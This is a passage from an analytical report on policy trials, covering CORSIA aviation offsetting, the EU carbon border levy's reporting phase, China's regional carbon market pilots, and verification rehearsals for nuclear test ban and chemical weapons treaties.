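The Council's decision covered only the pilot. The old average would apply again from 2024 unless governments agreed otherwise, so the airlines needed a second decision to keep their relief. According to ICAO's page on the reviews, the Council asked its technical committee in 2022 to compare the old average, 2019 emissions alone, and the midpoint between them. That autumn the assembly chose 85 percent of 2019 emissions, which is about the midpoint.

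The next table applies the three baselines to actual traffic. The totals come from the 2025 growth-factor document and ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2024). The last row is approximate.

| Baseline | Credits owed for 2023 | Credits owed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 alone | 0 | 1.7 million (0.5 percent) |
| 85 percent of 2019 | 31.5 million (9.5 percent) | 55.6 million (15.4 percent) |
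| Average of 2019 and 2020, about 70 percent of 2019 | 84 million (25 percent) | 110 million (30 percent) |

If the pilot's baseline had continued, airlines would have owed almost nothing for 2024 either. The 85 percent baseline was a concession compared with the 2016 text, since it halved what airlines would have owed. But it is stricter than the baseline negotiators had in mind in 2016, because they expected emissions in 2020 to be no lower than in 2019. Either way, governments did not keep the pilot's lenient rule. The strict 2016 rule was due to return automatically, which gave governments that wanted a tighter baseline bargaining power.

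The same assembly reduced the weight given to each airline's own growth, and that change has lasted. The pilot's results were available for the 2025 review, and ICAO's technical committee saw no technical reason to change the design again.

### What the pilot did test

Reporting started in 2019, two years before the pilot, and applies even to airlines from countries that have not volunteered for offsetting. Any airline that emits more than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights, in aircraft above 5.7 tonnes, must measure its emissions and have them independently verified. Airlines report to their governments by the end of April. Governments check whether the numbers are plausible, fill any gaps, and send the totals to ICAO by the end of July, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter January 2026* (2026).

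Emissions reporting works well. ICAO's *Introduction to CORSIA* reports that 121 governments submitted figures for 2023, covering 99 percent of emissions. For 2024, 128 governments reported, and total emissions rose to 597 million tonnes, compared with 608 million in 2019. ICAO had to estimate emissions for ten countries that sent nothing, down from 15 the year before, which ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025) calls a record low. ICAO also ran a training scheme in which experts from 16 countries helped 119 others.

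Airlines got no practice in paying during the CORSIA pilot because they had no reason to buy credits. The only reduction claimed for cleaner fuel was seven tonnes, by one American airline in 2022. Reviewing the pilot in *Technical Assessments in Support of the 2025 CORSIA Periodic Review*, ICAO's technical committee found that it still needed a way to get data on credit prices.

The pilot also did not require the step that later caused the most trouble, a promise from the project's host country to make the Paris adjustment to its own emissions account. From 2024, an airline can use a credit only if the host country has made that promise. In October 2024, ICAO's advisers estimated that approved programmes could issue between 900 million and more than 2 billion credits for the first phase if host governments authorized them. Two years later, IATA counted about 43 million.

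ICAO also discovered an error when the growth factor first rose above zero. On 31 October 2025 it published a factor of 15.9 percent for 2024. Within a month it began correcting the figure, which had wrongly included new airlines that the rules exempt at first. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025) announced the revision, and the final figure of 15.4 percent followed on 12 December. For the airline in the example, the difference was about 6,500 credits. In a pilot year, the same mistake would not have cost any airline money, and perhaps nobody would have looked for it.

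### A shortage of credits at $13 each

Airlines have until 31 January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024 to 2026. In late October 2026 IATA expected them to need between 169.5 million and 214.8 million, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2*. In 2025 ICAO's committee had forecast 105 to 150 million. IATA's estimate looks more realistic, because airlines already owe 55.6 million for 2024, and two more years at that rate would bring the total to 167 million.

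The 43 million credits ready for use would cover a fifth to a quarter of IATA's estimate. *CORSIA EEU Supply is Growing but not Fast Enough* (Thome, 2026) cites an IATA count of about 72 million credits under 42 letters of authorization from host governments, including credits that programmes have yet to issue. That still leaves a gap of around 150 million.

Host governments are slow to authorize projects for several reasons. Jessop and Twidale (2026) reported for Reuters, in *First global airline emissions scheme faces ‘a litmus test’*, that Brazil had not begun to authorize projects and was still finalizing its rules, and that Japan's officials blamed a lack of administrative capacity in some selling countries. Some governments fear that they will need the reductions for their own targets, a caution that the Paris accounting rules were meant to encourage. ICAO also rejects weak projects.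 Its advisers raised technical concerns about a cooking-stove company in Zimbabwe that had buyers lined up for about a million credits, and some of those buyers have since withdrawn.

Credits sold for only $12 to $13 in November 2026, a low price given how few there were. Britain has proposed a penalty of £100, or $134, for each tonne an airline fails to cover. If every airline faced that penalty, the reasoning that explained the price of Europe's trial allowances would imply that a $13 credit reflects about a one-in-ten chance of running short. The supply figures suggest the chance is much higher. Buyers therefore probably expect a late rush of credits, weak penalties in many countries, or another change to the rules. Several governments are still writing their penalties, and the Council's decision in 2020 is a precedent for relief.

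Airlines are mostly waiting to buy credits. Jessop and Twidale found that most of ten leading airline groups did not say in their filings how many credits they expected to need or had bought. Singapore Airlines had started buying, while Air France-KLM had not. By November, 1.5 million credits for this phase had been traded on one exchange and a platform it runs jointly with IATA, and aviation companies had bought more than half of them, according to Eco News' *CORSIA EEU Volume on Xpansiv CBL and IATA ACE Surpasses 1.5 Million* (2026). The 1.5 million credits are less than 1 percent of what airlines will need, although airlines can also buy directly from projects. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates that if prices rose to between $20 and $50, airlines would pay $3.6 billion to $9 billion, or 5 to 12 percent of the industry's projected profit for 2026.

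From 2027 China, India and Brazil must take part in CORSIA, which IATA expects to cover about 86 percent of international aviation emissions. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed a fallback in case CORSIA is still too weak. It would extend the EU carbon market, from 2029, to flights from Europe to destinations within 5,000 kilometers of Europe's largest central hub. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. The EU would reconsider if, by July 2032, governments had strengthened CORSIA and the countries taking part accounted for more than 70 percent of emissions.

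### The border levy's two years of reports

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is a levy on imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. It is gradually replacing the free allowances given to European manufacturers. For each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making a product, the importer has to buy a certificate at the EU carbon price. The importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad, and an amount for the free allowances that European producers still receive.

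Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel in 2026, and making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the benchmark for free allowances is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, European producers still get 97.5 percent of that, or 1.365 tonnes, for free in 2026. The importer must pay for the remaining 0.635 tonnes per tonne of steel. That takes 635 certificates, which cost about €51,000 at a carbon price of €80 per tonne. Once free allowances end, the same steel would need 2,000 certificates, costing €160,000 at the same price.

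Importers paid no levy during the trial, but they had to file a quarterly report giving the quantity of each product, the plant that made it, the emissions, and any carbon price paid abroad. The first report was due at the end of January 2024. National authorities could fine importers €10 to €50 per tonne of unreported emissions.

The online registry had technical faults at the first deadline, and the Commission gave affected importers another 30 days. German and Swedish authorities said that only about a tenth of the companies they expected had filed on time. Many small firms had not known that the law applied to imports as small as a box of screws. Others knew about the law but could not get emissions figures from their suppliers, who often had never calculated them or did not want to reveal how efficient their plants were.

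The Commission had published default values, which are standard estimates of each product's emissions, in case suppliers did not provide data. Importers could use them without limit in the first three reports. From the third quarter of 2024, they could use estimates for no more than 20 percent of the emissions in complex goods. Many suppliers still sent no data, so the Commission's guidance let importers document their failed attempts to get it, which national authorities could consider before fining anyone.

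The trial's defaults were the same for every country, and importers paid nothing when they used them. Since 2026, an importer that uses a default has had to buy certificates for the emissions it assumes. If the supplier in the example sends no data and the default for its steel is 2.5 tonnes, the importer needs 1,135 certificates instead of 635, which costs it another €40,000. The new defaults differ by country, and for most products the Commission adds a mark-up of 10 percent in 2026, rising to 30 percent from 2028. A steelmaker whose emissions are below the default now has a reason to share its figures. One whose emissions are above it may still prefer the default, so the Commission has to set the defaults high enough to make withholding data unprofitable. The trial could not show how high that is, because no supplier lost a sale by withholding data.

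### Why the EU let most importers go

In February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, apart from hydrogen and electricity. The Parliament and the governments agreed, and the change became law in October, ten weeks before the trial ended. Until then, the exemption had applied only to consignments worth up to €150. The Commission estimated that the new threshold would free about 182,000 importers, or 90 percent of the total, while still covering more than 99 percent of the emissions.

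This was the most useful change the EU made during the trial. For a firm that imports 50 tonnes of the steel in the example, the levy would apply to at most 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the cost of collecting the data could easily exceed the charge. The amended law forbids large importers from splitting their purchases among several companies to stay under the threshold.

The EU might have learned the same thing without a trial, however. Customs offices already knew who imported how much steel, so officials could have calculated the effect of a 50-tonne threshold before making 200,000 companies file reports. The trial added evidence of how hard the reports were for small firms, and it produced a large group of companies that complained. Their pressure led to a simpler rule with almost the same coverage, whereas Europe's manufacturers had used similar pressure to keep a valuable exemption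 for themselves.

The levy has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but importers have not yet paid it. The same amendment postponed the sale of certificates to February 2027, and importers have until the end of September 2027 to declare their 2026 imports and hand in certificates for them. Only authorized importers may bring in goods above the threshold, though companies that applied by the end of March 2026 could keep importing while they waited for a decision. An accredited body must also check any real emissions data that importers report, a check that was not required during the trial.

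Complaints about the EU carbon border levy grew as the charge took effect. In January 2026, France and Italy pressed the Commission to suspend it for fertilizer because farmers expected higher prices. Governments had little reason to ask for that during the trial period, when importers only had to file reports.

### What a trial without payment can reveal

In both trials, organizers quickly learned about problems that came up in routine reporting, including registries that crashed, suppliers without data, governments that needed training, and a threshold set in the wrong place. ICAO now has verified emissions for nearly all international flights, and the EU knows which products are difficult to measure. These gains matter because neither scheme could charge anyone without the data.

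The trials revealed much less about honesty. As in the climate convention's pilot, nobody gained from a false figure, so verifiers got little practice at detecting deliberate errors. Since 2026 importers have had a financial reason to accept low figures.

Reporting also doesn't test the later steps of a scheme. In CORSIA these included host-country authorization, the credit market, penalties, and part of the growth-factor formula, and problems emerged in each once airlines owed something. ICAO could have practiced these steps at little cost. Governments agreed on the Paris accounting rules in late 2021, so by 2023 ICAO could have calculated each airline's obligation on the later 85 percent baseline and collected 1 percent of it. All airlines together would have handed in about 315,000 credits, worth around $4 million at late-2026 prices. That would have been too few credits to build a market,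 and perhaps too little money to tempt anyone to cheat, but host governments would have had to issue their first authorizations for airlines while the shortage was still harmless. Airlines had only just survived the pandemic, partly with public money, and would probably have opposed even that.

Where the next phase was credible, some governments changed their behavior before anyone paid. Turkey, which sells the EU a lot of steel and cement, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for its own emissions trading system. Turkish companies could then pay for some of their carbon at home and deduct that payment from the levy. Turkey had other reasons, including its own climate targets, but the levy gave it a date to work towards. Airlines also had a date, but the low price of credits in late 2026 suggests that many of them doubted it would hold.

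## China's regional carbon markets as parallel trials

China tested carbon trading in seven regions, each with its own rules, before it opened a national market in 2021. These pilots cannot show how states bargain with one another, because all seven regions lie within one country. But they ran several designs side by side, while international trials have usually tested one at a time. The most systematic evidence on how pilots mislead the governments that run them also comes from China.

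### Seven sets of rules

In October 2011 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approved pilot markets in the cities of Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing and Shenzhen and the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei. Shenzhen began trading in June 2013, and Chongqing, the last to start, followed a year later. Together they covered 1,919 companies and institutions, with allowances for about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

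The commission left the design largely to the regions, and their choices differed widely (Zhang 2015, *Carbon Emissions Trading in China*). Shenzhen covered 635 companies in 26 sectors, including some that emitted only 5,000 tonnes a year. Hubei covered only companies that used at least as much energy as 60,000 tonnes of coal contains, which means emissions of well over 100,000 tonnes. Even so, the two markets covered similar shares of their regions' emissions, 38 percent in Shenzhen and 36 percent in Hubei.

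The central government set electricity prices, so power companies could not pass on the cost of carbon as European ones did. All seven pilots therefore also made large electricity users hold allowances for the emissions from generating the power they used.

Companies got most of their allowances free, but the regions calculated the amounts differently. Chongqing based them on each company's highest annual emissions from 2008 to 2012. Shenzhen fixed a total for each manufacturing sector and let companies compete for shares in several rounds. Those that held out until the last round got whatever remained. Guangdong made companies buy 3 percent of their allowances at a fixed 60 yuan (about $10) each before they could use the free 97 percent. By May 2014, 64 of its 242 companies had not bought any. One complained that competitors elsewhere in China did not have to pay. Guangdong cut the starting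 price to 25 yuan for the second year and raised it to 40 over four auctions.

Beijing announced that it could sell extra allowances if the price averaged more than 150 yuan over ten trading days, and buy some back if it averaged less than 20. Most other regions did not disclose what would make them intervene. Companies could not trade between regions, so trading could not close the price gaps between them. In 2019 the average price ranged from 83.3 yuan in Beijing to 6.9 in Chongqing (Zhang 2020, *Regional Pilots and Carbon Pricing in China*).

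### How nearly everyone complied

Five pilots had to settle their accounts for 2013 in the summer of 2014. Zhang's figures for them look excellent.

| Pilot | Main penalties | Deadline | Companies that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Fine of three to five times the market price | Extended by 12 days | 97.1 percent |
| Guangdong | Loss of twice the missing allowances the next year | Extended by 25 days | 98.9 percent |
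| Shanghai | Loss of the missing allowances; entry in credit record | Not extended | 100 percent |
| Shenzhen | Fine as in Beijing; loss of the missing allowances | Not extended | 99.4 percent |
| Tianjin | No fine; loss of some subsidies and loans | Extended twice | 96.5 percent |

The compliance rates depended heavily on officials pressing companies until they complied. Beijing published the names of 257 organizations that had missed the first deadline, more than half of those covered, and gave them until 27 June to comply. Guangdong let 18 companies with low emissions switch to only reporting their emissions. In Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, between 65 and 75 percent of the first year's trading took place in the last month.

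Shanghai and Shenzhen both sold extra allowances to companies that were short, but Shenzhen set its minimum price at half the market price, while Shanghai charged at least 20 percent more than the recent average price. Shanghai's rule protected companies that had bought early, and only two companies needed its sale.

Running several designs at once made such contrasts visible, but seven regions are too few to show which rule caused which result. Compliance rates in Tianjin, which had no fines, and Beijing, which had heavy ones, differed by less than a percentage point. Zhang credits Shanghai's perfect record partly to its practice of telling banks which companies had defaulted, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one city.

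Researchers also disagree about how much the pilots cut emissions. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of China's regional carbon market pilots in reducing firm emissions*, used company data and found substantial cuts, which Duke Kunshan University, where two of them work, puts at 16.7 percent for 2013 to 2015. The cuts were larger where prices were higher, trading was more active, and regions allocated allowances as a set quantity instead of a rate per unit of output. *Has China's Pilot Emissions Trading Scheme Influenced the Carbon Intensity of Output?* compared six whole regions with estimates of what they would have emitted without a market, and found a significant fall in emissions per unit of output only in Beijing and Guangdong. Regional totals include many companies outside the markets, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

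### What the national market left out

The commission planned a national market for eight sectors, but in December 2017 it cut the plan to power generation alone. Trading began in July 2021, about two years late. The national market's designers carried over outside verification and free allowances from the pilots, and their draft rules copied Shanghai's use of credit records.

Each power company receives allowances in proportion to the electricity it generates, so the total is not fixed. Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 allowances per megawatt-hour. A plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and generates a million megawatt-hours gets 800,000 allowances and must buy 100,000. If it doubles its output, it gets 1.6 million. A more efficient plant that emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour gains a surplus of 0.1 allowances for every extra megawatt-hour, so it can earn more from selling allowances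 by burning more coal.

Tying allowances to actual output avoids a mistake from Europe's trial, in which governments allocated too many allowances partly because they had to guess how fast output would grow. It also suited a country whose emissions were still rising. But it doesn't limit total emissions, and the pilots that came closest to limiting them had apparently cut emissions more.

The national market's early penalties were weaker than some of the pilots'. A 2019 draft would have fined companies two to five times the market price for each missing allowance. The rules in force in 2021 set a fine of 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, at most about $4,500, according to China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026). A company short of 100,000 allowances would have paid 5 million yuan to buy them at 50 yuan each, roughly the price at the time, but no more than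 30,000 yuan in fines. Regulators could also deduct the missing allowances from its next allocation, but that only delayed the cost.

From May 2024 the fine was five to ten times the market price, or 25 to 50 million yuan for the same company. Since August 2026 a company that misses the deadline has had to pay 1 to 5 million yuan immediately, and the larger fine if it also misses the second deadline. Beijing had linked its fines to the market price ten years before the national market did.

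False data were a further problem. A power company's emissions depend on how much carbon its coal contains. Companies without laboratory tests had to use a default value that regulators had deliberately set high, so a forged test could greatly reduce the allowances a company needed. In 2021 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, which had taken over climate policy, publicized a case of altered test reports in Inner Mongolia. In March 2022 it accused four consulting and testing firms of helping companies falsify coal samples or reports. The ministry then lowered the default, which reduced the gain from cheating, and required companies to file key data every month. The 2024 regulations added fines of at least 500,000 yuan for false reports. Zhang had warned in 2015 that the pilots' data varied in reliability because each region had written its own measurement rules.

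### Towards an absolute cap

The national market has covered steel, cement and aluminium smelting since 2025. Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) reports that the market covers 3,680 companies for 2026, which emit about 8.3 billion tonnes, more than 65 percent of China's carbon dioxide. Companies traded 235 million allowances in 2025 at an average price of about 62 yuan.

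Officials want to add petrochemicals and chemicals next, which would bring the share to about 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026). The ministry's 2027 list still includes only companies from the four current sectors, according to 每日经济新闻's *全国碳市场2027年度重点排放单位名录公布 共纳入3746家* (2026).

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised absolute caps by 2027 for industries with fairly stable emissions. The whole market is to have caps and a mix of free and paid allowances by 2030 (Gas Processing News, *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027*, 2025). The change has not yet reached companies, and in September 2026 the ministry kept free allocation tied to emissions per unit of output for steel, cement and aluminium (Mysteel, *China issues 2026 carbon allowance plan for steel,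 cement, aluminum sectors*, 2026). Under the new five-year plan, emissions per unit of product are to fall by about 3 percent, so total emissions can still rise if output grows faster than that.

The pilots were due to end in 2015 but are still running. ICAP lists 258 organizations in Guangdong's market, including paper mills, airlines and data centers, which the national market does not cover. Zhang warned in 2020 that closing the regional markets would also force officials either to cancel unused allowances, as the EU did after its trial, or to accept them in the national market. Officials have largely avoided that choice by keeping the pilots open.

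### Who gets to run a trial

Chinese ministries have tried hundreds of other policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 such experiments from 19,812 government documents dated 1980 to 2020. Just over half led to national policies.

The planning commission's guidance asks for test sites that are "fairly representative". Wang and Yang compared the test sites with places that did not take part, using economic output per person in the year before each experiment. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7 percent of the experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in about half of them.

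Officials' careers partly explain where experiments took place. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22 percent more likely to win promotion, and leaders with better prospects joined more experiments. Provinces where a minister had worked received 29 percent more experiments from that minister's ministry. Sites were less representative when local governments could volunteer than when ministries assigned the sites.

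Officials also tried harder during trials. Local governments spent about 5 percent more in the relevant part of the budget while testing a policy. When the policy went national, places that had not tested it did not increase their spending.

Wang and Yang then checked whether the central government allowed for such advantages. They looked at test counties whose land sale income rose because of interest rates and local terrain, which had nothing to do with the policy. If a county's land income doubled this way, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. The government seems to have attributed some of the effects of the county's good luck to the policy.

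After national adoption, a policy's effect on local economic growth was on average 74 percent smaller outside the test sites than it had been during the trial. Growth is a crude measure for a policy like carbon trading, and the figure combines the effects of site selection and extra effort, which Wang and Yang say are hard to separate. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025) has the same main findings.

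### Ten regions and three volunteers

Suppose a country has ten regions with equal emissions. A carbon market would cut emissions by 12, 10 and 8 percent in the three regions with the cheapest alternatives to coal, and by 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 percent in the others. The government asks for volunteers for a trial, and those three regions come forward because they expect to do well. They also hire extra inspectors for the trial, which adds 2 percentage points to each region's cut.

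| | Average cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| All ten regions under the national rule | 5 percent |
| The three volunteers without extra inspectors | 10 percent |
| The three volunteers as measured in the trial | 12 percent |

The trial makes the policy look more than twice as effective as it is, even though nobody has cheated and every measurement is correct. If the market is worth its cost only when it cuts emissions by at least 7 percent, the government will adopt a policy it should have rejected. A longer trial would only measure the same three regions more precisely. Choosing three regions at random would give the right answer on average, but any one selection could still be far off, so the government would do better to deliberately include both strong and weak regions.

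One of Wang and Yang's cases followed this pattern. From 2003 China gave more than 1,100 counties greater control over their finances. The first counties in the reform were much richer than average. Richer counties' economies benefited, while poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform nationwide would have had no net effect on growth, and the government did not extend it.

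One reason to start with capable places is that, as *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) argues using Wang and Yang's data, skilled officials can work out the details of a policy and pass on their experience. This makes sense when the aim is to find faults in a registry or a reporting form. But if ministries chose sites for this reason, complex policies should have had the most favorable sites, and Wang and Yang found a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

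A government that knows its sites are unusual can also correct for it. In simulations in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024), policymakers who tested a program where they expected the largest benefits did worst when they took the results at face value, and lost less when they allowed for the bias.

Zhang writes that the commission deliberately chose carbon pilots at different stages of development, while Wang and Yang describe all seven as among the country's most developed places. Hubei and Chongqing were close to the national average in 2011, but none of the pilots was in a major coal region such as Shanxi or Inner Mongolia. *Evaluating regional carbon emissions trading in China* still uses the pilots' results to forecast cuts of 18 to 20 percent in the other regions under a national market. Even if those results were typical, the forecast would not apply to the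 market that opened in 2021, which had no fixed limit on total emissions and at first covered only power companies.

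## Verification rehearsals before arms control treaties

Arms control negotiators have more often tested ways to check compliance with a rule before anyone had accepted it, whereas China's carbon pilots tested a rule by applying it. Seismologists ran a trial network for detecting nuclear explosions ten years before governments began negotiating a complete test ban. Chemical companies let practice inspectors into their plants while diplomats were still drafting the ban on chemical weapons. These rehearsals handed out no allowances or credits, so they left no firms with an asset to defend, but they also could not make any government sign a treaty.

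### Three tests of a seismic network

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Seismic stations record the waves' strength and arrival times, and analysts compare the times from several stations to locate the source. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to study whether such a network could verify compliance with a test ban. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that the British delegation proposed up to 170 monitoring posts. These would have identified 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100. Nobody built the posts, and the treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

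After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish seismologists, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that only a standing group with a political mandate would get results. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. By 1978 the group had proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would send their data to international centers. It tried out parts of this design on a small scale and then ran three large tests. The table draws on the group's own reports and on Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*

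| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 42 days | Five years |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data centers | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Data | Short summaries of each signal | Summaries and recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |

No talks on a complete ban were under way in 1984, because the United States had decided in 1982 not to resume them. During the test, stations sent their summaries over the telecommunication system that weather services use. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), only 74 percent of the messages reached the data centers at first, and 83 percent after stations had sent some again. The rate was 96 percent for Europe and 40 percent for Peru. Most of the losses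 probably came from poor organization, such as wrong message headers and countries announcing their participation too late. The group had allowed two weeks to set up communications and afterwards recommended at least six. Quarry blasts and small local tremors also overwhelmed some analysts, and one Antarctic station recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus.

By 1991 most stations could send the recordings themselves, and centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analyzed the same data. The centers often disagreed. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) found that only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centers. The centers could not match more than half of the detected signals to any event. Bulletins usually came out a day or two after the seven-day deadline, and a few were more than two weeks late.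 For the next test the group replaced the four centers with one, in Arlington, Virginia.

That center ran almost without interruption from January 1995 and produced a daily bulletin. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) lists what still needed work, including backup systems, estimates of event depth, and a way to prove that nobody had altered the data.

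The missing proof of authenticity points to a weakness in all three tests, which is that the participants were cooperating. The signals came mostly from earthquakes and quarries, and no government tried to hide an explosion, for example by setting it off in a large cavity to muffle the waves. In 1991 the group had not yet begun to study how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although it called the subject crucial. Cold War evidence is more reassuring. Researchers later checked the recordings of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic station that opened around 1970, against American and Soviet test records. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the station had registered every test, but few of those tests were as small as the ones a cheat would try to hide.

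### From test network to treaty network

Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The third seismic test ran during the talks, and the negotiators used it directly. In autumn 1995 they asked the group for enough technical material to settle the treaty's list of auxiliary stations (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995).

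The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. By August 1996, 32 of the primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary ones were already taking part in the test. The negotiators left the test's other 11 primary and 52 auxiliary stations out of the treaty network. Many of these were in North America, Europe and Australia and had joined the test because they were available, but the treaty needed more even coverage, including in regions where communications were poor.

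The owners of the rejected stations held no permits that lost value, unlike Europe's manufacturers, who had free allowances. They had bought equipment, but they could still use it to study earthquakes. The group could also reduce four data centers to one without anyone losing revenue.

The seismic design became a model for the treaty's three other networks, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material in the air. The center in Virginia kept running until early 2000, and its software moved to the new treaty organization in Vienna in stages, the last in early 2002. Many members of the group later worked for the organization or represented their governments there.

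The treaty partly locked in its monitoring network by listing each station in an annex. Seismologists have since built many more stations of equal quality. Dahlman estimates that in some areas these newer stations together can detect far more than the treaty's network, and warns that monitoring systems fixed by treaty may become obsolete.

### Two ways to measure a bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions for peaceful purposes. Neither country ratified the treaties, although both said they would respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations and wanted better ways to check compliance before ratifying.

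The accusation depended on converting the strength of seismic waves into explosive yield, and the conversion differs from place to place. Seismologists have since used formulas close to these, with yields in kilotons:

Soviet site in Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

American site in Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1 in Kazakhstan but only 5.7 in Nevada, because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves. Applying the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would give an estimate of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials corrected for this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

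The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Before a nuclear test, a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger bomb produces a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens more quickly. *Test ban compliance*, published in *Science*, set out the dispute.

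| | Seismic measurement | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruments are | Often thousands of kilometers away | In a hole next to the bomb |
| What it needs | Knowledge of the rock under the test site | The host's consent and a foreign crew at the site |
| Accuracy claimed by American officials | Within a factor of two | Within about 30 percent |
| Use under a complete ban | Can detect secret tests | None, because nobody would announce a test |

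The last row explains why supporters of a complete ban distrusted the American proposal. If governments concentrated on measuring large, announced tests, they would learn nothing about detecting small, secret ones. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the negotiations, accuse test ban opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. A few test explosions of known size at each site would have removed much of the uncertainty.

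In 1987 American and Soviet weapons specialists came to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments decided to settle the matter by experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. At both sites each country used its own version of the cable method, and the two countries exchanged seismic recordings. Unlike the Geneva tests, this Joint Verification Experiment involved two adversaries and real nuclear explosions.

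In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that included both methods tried in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a country could lay cables at the other's test site or record the explosion at seismic stations on the other's territory. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with bringing about ratification. But the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion.

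### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Some ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A ban on chemical weapons therefore had to include inspections of private plants, whose owners worried that inspectors would leak their recipes and customer lists to competitors.

In 1988 the negotiators in Geneva asked governments to hold trial inspections in their own countries, and more than a dozen did so over the next few years. A company volunteered a plant, and officials or experts, usually from the same country, acted as the international inspectors. They went through the records, toured the plant and took samples.

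The trials showed that inspectors could not rely on a company's books alone. Suppose a plant reports that it bought 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, used 70 and has 30 in store. If the inspectors' measurements could be off by three tonnes, they cannot rule out that the plant has diverted enough to make almost four tonnes of mustard gas. Plants that make many products in the same vessels are even harder to check. Inspectors therefore also had to look at the equipment and test samples for chemicals that should not be there, although a full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's recipe.

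The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, has rules that deal with most of these problems.

| Problem | Rule in the convention |
|---|---|
| Samples can reveal a recipe | Inspectors analyze samples on site where possible and look for the chemicals that the convention lists |
| Photographs can reveal equipment | The host takes the photographs that inspectors ask for |
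| Inspectors don't know the plant | For plants with the more sensitive chemicals, the government and the inspectorate usually agree on procedures after a first visit |
| Long visits disrupt production | Visits last at most 96 hours at those plants and 24 hours at most others |

The American chemical industry's main association helped to negotiate these rules and supported the convention when the US Senate approved it in 1997, by 74 votes to 26. The trials probably helped win that support, because companies had seen what an inspection would involve and had influenced the rules before anyone imposed them. The companies mostly wanted to protect their secrets, and negotiators could allow that without weakening the ban much.

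Britain used its own military facilities to practice inspections of sites where another country suspects a violation. Its officials found that they could protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers and letting inspectors choose a number of rooms at random to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this "managed access". It also gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the suspected site.

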